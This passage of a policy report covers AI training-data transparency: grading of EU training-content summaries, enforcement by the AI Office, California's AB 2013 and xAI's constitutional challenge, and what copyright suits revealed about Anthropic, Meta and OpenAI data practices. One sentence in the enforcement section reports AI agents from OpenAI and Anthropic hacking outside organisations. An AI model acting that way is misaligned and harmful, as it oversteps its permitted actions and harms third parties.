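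Open Future, which had proposed its own blueprint for the template, critiqued the final version in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*. It recognised its categories of sources in the final version and welcomed the coverage of every training stage. But it had wanted precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, and complained that the AI Office asked only for broad ranges.

The form is easier to defend as a tool for people with legal claims, which is its purpose under the Act. The notice also mentions a wider benefit, that researchers could evaluate the "potential risks and harms associated with the data used". But a size range and a list of source types would not help them much with this unless they could also download the named datasets and study them.

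### Five summaries in January, eighty by December

For several months, hardly any developers complied. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, first searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. Their wider search had found five documents by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty took effect. Four came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, a Polish project called SpeakLeash, and the image company Bria AI. The fifth, a file Microsoft posted with its Phi-4 model, resembled the template but did not have the template's title.

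Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. Some companies had published a little about their data in other documents. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quoted Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which describes some of the data sources only by category, such as data from Google's business operations and from its workforce. In March, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) still reported no published summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

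Blankvoort and colleagues also devised a way to grade the summaries. They split the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gives its name and, separately, its contact details. Each check scores 1, 0.5 or 0, weighted by importance. Checks for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency grade, while checks for accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness grade, which is meant to reflect whether people could act on the information. The calculation leaves out fields that do not apply and treats optional fields as compulsory, which rewards developers who volunteer more.

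The best and worst of the first five were the summary for Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, and Microsoft's document for Phi-4. Their transparency scores, rounded:

| Part of the summary | Apertus | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The document itself | 87% | 87% |
| General information | 75% | 71% |
| Public datasets | 100% | 4% |
| Private datasets | 100% | 54% |
| Crawled data | 100% | 0% |
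| User data | 100% | 0% |
| Synthetic and other data | 100% | 9% |
| Processing | 100% | 52% |
| Overall | 93% (A) | 33% (D) |

Apertus received an A+ for usefulness and Phi-4 received an F. Microsoft did about as well as the Swiss team behind Apertus on layout and general facts about the model, so the sections about data account for nearly all of the difference. The Swiss team filled in every field and marked the ones that did not apply. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which does not tell readers where the data came from. Its file also left out the questions about user data. However, Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, before the duty took effect, and may not have intended the file as an official summary.

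Even an A+ is no evidence that a summary is true, because the grading compares summaries with the template and nobody compared them with the training data. Some of Apertus's perfect scores also come from sections that barely applied to it, where a clear "no" can earn full marks. Bria received a B+ for transparency and an A for usefulness after stating that it trained only on licensed data, the category in which developers have to disclose least. Its summary may satisfy the Act, but readers would not know whose pictures the model was trained on.

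Coverage has improved a great deal since then. By December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the project's website at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries, of which the researchers had graded 64. They also listed 46 models that, on a preliminary assessment, needed a summary but did not seem to have one. The table gives a selection from their results:

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
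|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Midjourney | 1 | D | D+ | 0 |
| IBM | 0 | – | – | 4 |

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+ on the two measures, while the small French developer Pleias received an A+ on both for its Baguettotron and Monad models. Only 11 of the 64 summaries earned a B+ or better for usefulness. Adobe's was the only one of these from a large company, and most of the others came from open projects and small developers. Many of those developers had published their sources anyway and had less to lose by filling in the form.

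Most of the major developers received a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. On the website, the AI Accountability Lab lists common problems, including vague and incomplete information and documents that are hard to find. There is no official register, so some of the 46 missing summaries may exist on pages the researchers did not find. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the AI Office host all the summaries on one portal, which would make it much easier to tell which are missing.

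These results look quite different from those of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. IBM had a perfect score for data in the 2025 index, yet the researchers could not find a summary for four of its models. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored zero for data in the index, and all three have now published summaries. The law has therefore led these three companies to disclose some information about their data, although their grades suggest that they disclosed little. IBM's missing summaries are probably due more to paperwork than to secrecy.

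### Enforcement since August 2026

During the first year, developers who ignored the duty faced no penalty, because the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can now request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

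The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Mätzler describes the Office as very cooperative until then. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published two days later, reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their security measures and the access they give to outside evaluators. It reports that the Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

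Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the European Commission had contacted developers who had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission has treated the missing forms mainly as a copyright matter, consistent with its July reply to Parliament, which described the summary as support for compliance with copyright law. The safety questions Virkkunen described concerned protecting models from theft, giving evaluators access and monitoring use, but not training data.

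If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for failing to respond. A separate regulation, in force since 10 August, governs the later stages. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page describes the regulation's rules on access to models, the appointment of independent experts, and a company's right to respond to preliminary findings before a fine.

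In a written statement in September, Virkkunen repeated that the Commission was prepared to take every step needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). But the AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision or fine over a training-data summary by early December. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the first test of the rules concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations.

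Staffing may be part of the reason. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, and that staffing and budget constraints have hampered enforcement of the Act. The office can easily prove that a summary is missing, but it needs more effort to decide whether a vague one is "sufficiently detailed", especially when the template accepts general descriptions in most fields.

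The European Commission states that the AI Office may verify whether a developer has completed the template correctly, but will not assess individual works or check whether particular content went into training. An author who suspects that a summary is false will have to use the courts or mediation. For most models, officials could compare the public summary with the confidential file, though the same developer writes both.

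An insider could be more useful, because an engineer who helped build a corpus is one of the few people who could recognise that a source is missing from the list. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations.

Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They can leave out information that no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, as long as they state and justify the gaps. The later deadline presumably applies to Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024 and whose corpus it described only in four broad categories. Meta would have to name the largest public datasets it used, or explain why it no longer can.

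## Can a law force developers to disclose their training data?

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of its training data online. The duty covers systems released as far back as January 2022, and unlike the EU, California gives the developers of older models no grace period. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued three days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the US Constitution.

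The courts have so far refused to suspend AB 2013, and several major developers have posted summaries. But California has defended the law partly by stressing how little it requires, so the case may not settle whether a government can make developers disclose the kind of record an auditor would need.

### What AB 2013 requires

The summary must address twelve topics, which appear in the extracts from the first court ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a blog by law professors:

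1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the datasets further the intended purpose of the system
3. The number of data points, which may be in general ranges
4. The types of data points
5. Whether the datasets include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. Whether they include personal information
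8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. Whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified them, and for what purpose
10. The period of collection, and whether it continues
11. The dates when the developer first used them
12. Whether development involved synthetic data

Half of these topics begin with "whether", so a developer could answer much of the list in a few words. The list omits the data mixture. Topic 9 covers the purpose of any cleaning but does not mention rules, thresholds or the amount removed.

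That topic still goes a little further than the EU template, which leaves filtering for safety to optional comments. A developer who removed papers on nerve agents arguably has to disclose that in California, at least in general terms. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group that supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that without transparency outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done so. A sentence about removing "harmful content" might satisfy topic 9, but an evaluator would still not know how much of it got past the filter.

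According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law covers free services and has no general exemption for small companies or for models with downloadable weights. Developers must also post a disclosure before releasing a substantial update, which can include a retrained or fine-tuned model. The exemptions are for systems used only for security and integrity, for operating aircraft, or for defence and national security if only federal bodies can use them.

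The statute does not specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary groups the data for its systems into broad sources: public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. An illustrator could learn from the summary that OpenAI uses public material, but not whether it used any of her drawings.

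Anthropic has also posted a summary. Both companies' disclosures appear general, OpenAI's especially so, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a January commentary. At that point, California's Attorney General had not issued guidance or taken action against anyone. So in practice "high-level" has meant broad categories of data, though nobody has ruled that these are enough.

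### xAI's three claims

xAI published a limited summary of its own on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued. It then asked a federal court in California for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it during the lawsuit. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026.

The state had argued that xAI lacked standing because it did not face enough of a threat to bring the case. Bernal disagreed, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), because xAI had disclosed some information and clearly did not want to disclose more, and the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. To win an injunction, however, xAI also had to show that it was likely to succeed on one of its constitutional claims.

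**Taking of trade secrets.** The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Under California law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret.

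*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims trade secrets in the sources of xAI's datasets, their sizes and the methods for cleaning them. xAI argues that AB 2013 takes this property outright, because publishing a trade secret ends its secrecy. Alternatively, xAI relies on a balancing test for regulations that reduce the value of property, which considers the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. To support its claim about expectations, xAI says it began investing in early 2023, before the bill existed.

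That history helps xAI more with its earlier models than with its later ones. As Sokhansanj explains, the question is whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality under the law when it developed the information. xAI released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before the governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024. It released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, when it should have known that disclosure was coming.

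The legal guide Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes Bernal's order as accepting that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets". But he found that xAI had described the industry instead of its own secrets. xAI said in its complaint that AI companies' datasets overlap and that the differences matter. According to PPC Land, xAI did not allege that its datasets were unique or meaningfully larger or smaller than others, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

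Describing a secret in a public lawsuit is awkward, but courts can protect the details. xAI's own motion cites a protective order that a court issued for training data in a case against OpenAI. xAI could file the specifics under a similar order and try again.

**Compelled speech.** The First Amendment protects a speaker's right to stay silent, which can include the right not to state facts. How much protection xAI gets depends on which test the courts apply. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains what each test would mean for other AI disclosure laws, such as California's SB 53, which requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks.

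| Test | What California would have to show | Who favours it | Likely effect on other disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a rule tightly fitted to it | xAI | Nearly all would be at risk |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | The district court | They could survive, but companies would have a stronger basis for suing |
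| Relaxed review (*Zauderer*) | The disclosures are factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome | California and its supporters | They would be much safer |

xAI argues for strict scrutiny because AB 2013 dictates the content of its speech. It also calls the exemptions a form of discrimination between viewpoints, since a developer of defence software may stay silent while a developer of creative-writing software may not. Sokhansanj considers that second argument weak, and it is hard to see what opinion an aircraft system expresses.

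Bernal thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, which gets less protection. He reasoned that the summaries give people information about a product they may use. A customer who plans to ask a model medical questions, for example, might want to know whether the developer trained it on certain medical data. Bernal was tempted to apply the *Zauderer* test but chose intermediate scrutiny, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising.

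xAI had objected that consumers care about how a model performs and can do nothing with facts about datasets. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of them. But he also said that evidence might eventually show that high-level summaries have limited value for consumers, or that the law demands more than it needs to. xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this claim, which fell short of a likelihood.

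A law must give people fair notice of what it requires, and xAI argued that AB 2013 is too vague to do so. The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", and its twelve topics are only a minimum, so xAI said a company cannot tell whether to write 100 words or 100 pages. Bernal replied that xAI had used "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint, and that a list need not be exhaustive to give fair notice. He left a more technical problem for later. The statute refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to data used in its "development". xAI says the second group is much larger, because developers gather and test datasets that they never train on.

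Bernal was deciding only whether to suspend the law temporarily. He did not make a final ruling that AB 2013 is constitutional, that xAI's data practices are not trade secrets, or that the summary xAI has posted is good enough.

### The appeal

xAI took the refusal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard argument on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The disclosure duty remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeals court rules. Even a win for xAI at this stage could be limited to temporary relief.

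California's main reply is that the summaries are ordinary product information. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the Attorney General's brief, which describes facts that help people choose between AI models as "classic commercial speech". On trade secrets, the state's lawyers say the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI still has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

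The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting the state against xAI's compelled-speech challenge to AB 2013. In its summary of the brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Institute says courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that help accurate information about commercial products circulate. Under that test, it says, AB 2013 serves the state's interest in informing users and does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly.

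In another supporting brief, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and a coalition of scholars and civil society groups compare the summary to the ingredients list on a food packet. They argue that food companies' frequent reluctance to print the list does not make it political speech. They also note that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets. The comparison is fair for broad categories, but it would help the state less if it ever wanted proportions or methods, because food labels list ingredients without giving the recipe.

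Nine days before the hearing, the same appeals court ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), it let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but held that requiring them to report emissions elsewhere in their supply chains, or climate-related financial risks, likely violated the First Amendment. If the xAI panel made a similar distinction, the requirements to disclose dates and dataset sizes would probably be easier to defend than topic 2, which requires a developer to explain how its data serve a purpose.

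At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. More general summaries are less of a threat to trade secrets, but the state would have more trouble showing that they help anyone choose a model. xAI's position is also difficult, because it says the same facts are useless to consumers and a roadmap for competitors. Both claims could be true of a filter's threshold, but it is hard to see how a phrase like "publicly available data" would help a competitor.

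### Which details have competitive value?

xAI treats its dataset information more or less as one large secret, but some details would help a rival far more than others:

| Detail | What a rival could do with it | What AB 2013 expressly requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Collect or license the same data | Sources or owners |
| Size | Estimate how much more data it needs | Number of data points, in ranges |
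| Mixture | Copy the proportions without paying for the experiments | Nothing |
| Filtering rules | Copy the rules and thresholds | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why |

Developers have the weakest case for keeping the size of their training data secret. Most of the developers in Islam and Zaman's audit already publish it, and a law could require only a range, which reveals less than an exact figure.

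The case for secrecy about sources depends on how unusual they are. In xAI's example, many developers looking for legal data would think of the courts' own websites, but fewer might use Justia, a site that republishes legal documents. If a developer named Justia, competitors could start collecting from it the next day. Competitors would learn nothing new if the developer named Common Crawl. The case for keeping a privately licensed archive secret falls somewhere in between, because a rival would still need the owner's permission, and an exclusive contract could keep the rival from getting the data.

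CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own proprietary information. The objection has some moral force, but it does not settle the legal question. xAI cites a federal court ruling in California that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret.

The mixture probably has the most competitive value for its length. A competitor could copy a handful of percentages without repeating trials like the Olmo 3 team's, though those percentages might work less well for a different corpus. Filtering rules can take just as much experimentation to develop, yet Meta disclosed more about its filtering for Llama 3.1 than about its sources, perhaps for legal reasons as much as competitive ones.

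AB 2013 therefore does not expressly require developers to disclose the details with the strongest claim to secrecy, apart from unusual data sources. Safety evaluators would want those details most. A law that required developers to publish them would make xAI's trade secret argument much stronger than it is now.

Filing the records confidentially with a regulator would solve most of the trade secret problem, because a rival cannot copy a data mixture it never sees. AB 2013 gives developers no way to mark anything as confidential, but Sokhansanj points out that SB 53 lets them redact trade secrets from what they publish. The EU already requires a confidential technical file for most general-purpose models. Records could still leak, and officials could later take jobs in the industry, but a government could reduce these risks with secure storage and penalties for disclosure.

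Confidential filing might also help with the First Amendment. Bernal's order distinguished laws that make companies report to the government from laws that make them address the public directly, which normally face strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. But California has justified AB 2013 as a way of informing consumers, and a confidential filing would not inform them or help the illustrator. The state would need a different justification, such as public safety, and staff who could understand the filing.

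### The incentive to say little

Besides protecting trade secrets, a developer may be vague to avoid copyright claims. Topics 1 and 5 call for a company to name its sources and state whether they contain copyrighted material. Supporters of the law see this as a benefit. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, says disclosures can help identify potential copyright concerns. A company's lawyers could see the same disclosures as a risk, because a potential claimant may learn which dataset to search for her work.

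The penalty for withholding training data information could be far smaller than the copyright damages that disclosure could lead to. AB 2013 names no enforcing agency and sets no penalty of its own, so it would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 20 undocumented models, the maximum would be $50,000. US copyright law allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If a training data summary led the owners of 10,000 eligible works to sue and win, the minimum damages would be $7.5 million.

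This comparison is rough. Courts have some freedom in counting violations, and they can order a company to publish as well as pay. The law is also unsettled on when training on copyrighted works infringes copyright, so a named source does not guarantee a successful claim. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department requested money to monitor and enforce the duty, so the state does seem to intend some enforcement. Still, a developer that publishes nothing is an easy target for enforcement. Companies have understandably chosen to publish four broad categories, which gives them an arguable defence and reveals almost nothing that a claimant could use.

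A legislature could change this calculation by raising penalties, or by specifying the minimum detail required so that a vague answer clearly breaks the law. It could also limit how claimants may use a disclosure in court, although authors would not welcome that.

### Britain and the US Congress

The British debate has been about copyright almost from the start. In December 2024, the government proposed a copyright exception that would let developers train on works unless the owners opted out, along with greater transparency about training data. Many writers and musicians objected to the exception but wanted the transparency. In the House of Lords, the film director Beeban Kidron led several attempts to add a disclosure duty to the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The government used its majority in the Commons to remove these amendments.

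The Act instead required ministers to report on copyright and AI, including on disclosure by developers. In the March 2026 report, the government said it no longer had a preferred option for changing copyright law. Campaigners were still petitioning for mandatory disclosure that summer. Linking disclosure to copyright has had a downside, because transparency about training data would also matter for privacy and safety, and neither depends on how Parliament resolves the argument over the copyright exception.

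The TRAIN Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2025, is more targeted than AB 2013. PPC Land describes it as a parallel federal effort to make developers disclose their use of copyrighted works. The bill would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on her work obtain a subpoena from the clerk of a federal court. The developer would then have to hand over copies of the works it used, or records that identify them with certainty. If it refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

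For copyright owners, this would come close to the membership access that Shen and colleagues could not find in any existing policy. It would also reverse the incentive to keep poor records, since a developer without a usable log would struggle to rebut the presumption. Because the developer would answer only the claimant, it would reveal less of its corpus to competitors than it would by publishing a detailed list. Only copyright owners could use the procedure, so privacy regulators and safety evaluators would gain nothing directly. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

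## What has copyright litigation revealed about training data?

A copyright owner who sues an AI developer in the United States can obtain information the developer has not published. If the complaint is plausible enough for the case to proceed, the court can make the developer hand over documents, answer questions under oath and let experts search its training data. Authors and newspapers have used these powers against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Some of what they found is now public and can be compared with the companies' own descriptions of their data.

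### How a court gets at the data

American lawyers call this stage discovery. Each side sends the other written questions and requests for documents, and interviews the other side's witnesses under oath. A party can object that a request is irrelevant or too burdensome for the size of the case, and a judge settles the dispute. Legal advice is usually protected from disclosure. A party that hands over a protected document by mistake can normally demand it back, which is called a clawback.

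A corpus is too big and too valuable to send to an opponent, so the parties negotiate an inspection. In authors' California lawsuit against OpenAI, the two sides agreed in September 2024 that the authors' lawyers and experts could examine training data in a secure room at the company's offices, on a computer with no internet connection. They could take notes but not take the data away.

The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, used virtual machines set up by OpenAI to search the training data for its articles. In November 2024, after the newspaper's lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI engineers erased the search data on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the folder structure and file names, so the Times could no longer use it to determine where its articles had been used to build the models. The newspaper's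 lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change the Times had requested.

The public sees only part of what the experts see, because protective orders keep most of the material confidential. The rest becomes public when a party quotes it in a filing or a judge relies on it in a ruling.

### Anthropic's library

The most detailed public account comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action that the authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson filed in August 2024. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), by Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the evidence. In early 2021, Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July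 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from another pirate site, the Pirate Library Mirror.

Anthropic later became less keen on training on pirated books, for legal reasons. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey wrote to some publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team bought millions of print books instead, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. The scans joined the pirated files in a central library that Anthropic planned to keep forever.

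Engineers copied selections from this library into the mixtures for particular models. According to the evidence Alsup cites, Anthropic trained on at least two portions of LibGen, six of the Pirate Library Mirror and three of the scanned books. The engineers compared the effects of using more books, fewer books and different books, and came to value well-edited writing most. The authors said that the models had memorised books almost word for word, and Alsup assumed this was true because he did not need to decide it. Software around Claude stopped such text from reaching users, and the authors did not claim that any had got through.

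An evaluator would probably have learned most from a spreadsheet showing what various training mixtures contained. Anthropic gave it to the authors suing it, then clawed it back in April 2025, and the dispute was unresolved when Judge Alsup ruled in June. He noted that Anthropic could have offered the information without an order, and he held the gaps in the evidence against the company because it was claiming fair use (the US rule that permits some copying without permission). A company that leaves a field vague in the EU template or in its California summary faces no comparable disadvantage.

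Alsup ruled that using the books to train models was fair use, because the models produced new text and did not pass copies on to the public. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for. Downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not fair use, even if some of them later went into training. Anthropic's liability therefore came from acquiring and keeping the files, including files it never trained on, which a summary of training data would not mention.

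### Anthropic's own description

A month before the ruling, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' testing and safety. In it, the company said it trained the models on public information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, material from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data it had generated itself. It also said that its crawler followed robots.txt and did not enter pages that required a login.

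The table compares what a reader could have learned from that description with what a fully completed EU summary would have to include.

| What the court evidence showed | In the 2025 system card | In a complete EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books | No | Only if it trained the released model on them; it would have to name a collection only if it was large |
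| It bought and scanned millions of print books | No mention of books | Yes, in general terms, if it trained the released model on them |
| It chose books for the quality of their writing | No | No |
| It tested different selections of books in different models | No | No |

The ruling covers several years and does not identify most of the models involved, so the system card may fairly describe the two models it covers. But even a careful reader of the card would not have suspected that the pirated library existed. Anthropic's description of its crawler may be entirely accurate, but it does not reveal the library because the company did not collect the pirated books by crawling websites.

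The settlement shows why it matters which models a training data record covers. *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms that represented the authors, reports that Anthropic certified it had not used material from LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror in any commercial model. Yet the court had evidence that the company trained models on portions of both. Both can be true if those were research models that Anthropic never sold. Earlier in the case, Anthropic had objected to giving information about copies made for anything other than its commercial models.

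If so, an accurate summary of the training data for every released version of Claude could leave out both libraries, even though the experiments may have taught Anthropic which kinds of books to buy. xAI complains that California's law might cover data used in "development" as well as in training, and the Anthropic case suggests why a regulator would want the law to cover both.

### Who could claim from the settlement

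The parties settled in August 2025, before a trial scheduled for December. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* reports that Anthropic had complained of "inordinate pressure" to settle, with possible damages of more than $1 trillion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. A new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. By then, authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have since appealed.

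The list of books eligible for the settlement is much shorter than the list of downloads. Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit* explains that a work needed a standard book identifier and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office, and that many of the seven million files were duplicates or not books. An author could still search the list by title, which is close to membership access, but a match shows only that Anthropic downloaded the book, not that any model learned from it.

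The lawyers could compile the list because Anthropic had downloaded catalogues of titles, authors and identifiers along with the two large libraries. Books3 came with little more than file names. Alsup refused to let authors with books in Books3 sue as a group, partly because it would have been too hard to establish which books the files contained, and the settlement does not cover them. Anthropic therefore paid $1.5 billion over the two better-documented collections and nothing over Books3 in this case. Other developers could draw the unfortunate lesson that keeping good records increases their legal liability.

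Anthropic must also destroy the two libraries and any copies made from them. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) gives the deadline as 30 days after the final judgment or the end of any legal duty to preserve evidence. Authors naturally want this, but it is a loss for auditors because nobody will later be able to compare the files with Anthropic's claim that its commercial models never used them.

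### Meta and OpenAI

Meta's February 2023 paper on its first Llama model named Books3 as a source of training data. Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta that July and cited the paper in their complaint. Less than two weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 without naming its sources. Meta had presumably made that decision before it was sued, so the lawsuit can't explain the change, but Meta's lawyers may well have anticipated the risk.

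Discovery in *Kadrey v. Meta* then revealed what the later papers had left out. Meta had looked into licensing books, but when that stalled, and after staff had raised the question with its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, it used books from LibGen instead. In 2024 it downloaded more from Anna's Archive, a site that combines several pirate libraries. Readers could not have told from the four broad categories in Meta's paper on Llama 3.1 that the company had used pirated novels.

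Questioning the model would not have helped much either. Meta's expert tried prompts designed to extract the authors' books and never got more than about 50 words from any of them. The evidence that Meta had used the books came from the company's files.

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in June 2025 that Meta's training was fair use. He stressed that the 13 authors then involved had presented almost no evidence of harm to the market for their books, and that authors with better evidence might win. A claim that Meta had distributed pirated copies while downloading them remained undecided. The authors have since asked Chhabria for permission to appeal his fair-use ruling, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that the case was still active at the end of July 2026.

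The litigation against OpenAI shows that a developer can publish the exact proportions of its training data without disclosing where the data came from. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the sizes of two collections called Books1 and Books2 and reported that each supplied 8 per cent of the training mixture. That is more than most companies now publish about any model, but OpenAI did not explain where the books came from. Court filings later traced them largely to LibGen and showed that OpenAI had deleted both collections in 2022, before it released ChatGPT. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over internal messages about the deletion.

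In 2020, the GPT-3 table showed that books made up about a sixth of the training text. This could have been useful to a safety evaluator, but an author could not have used the table to find out whether her novel was included.

In April 2025, a judicial panel combined the New York Times case with other lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. The Times started with much better evidence than most claimants have. Its complaint included about 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles, and cited figures showing that its website was one of the largest sources in a filtered 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein, who had not yet ruled on fair use, upheld an order for OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. These are evidence of how people use the model rather than of what is in its training data.

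### A claimant without evidence

Like Company, a Hungarian business that runs local news sites, had no such evidence when it sued Google over the Gemini chatbot. It based its claim on the right that EU law gives press publishers over online use of their publications. Its main example concerned a July 2023 article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton.

When someone asked Gemini to summarise the article, it described a special pool on a particular peninsula, with measurements, and the objections of critics, none of which was in the article (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). The measurements were also inconsistent, since a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep would hold 1,875 cubic metres of water, and Gemini gave the volume as 1,000.

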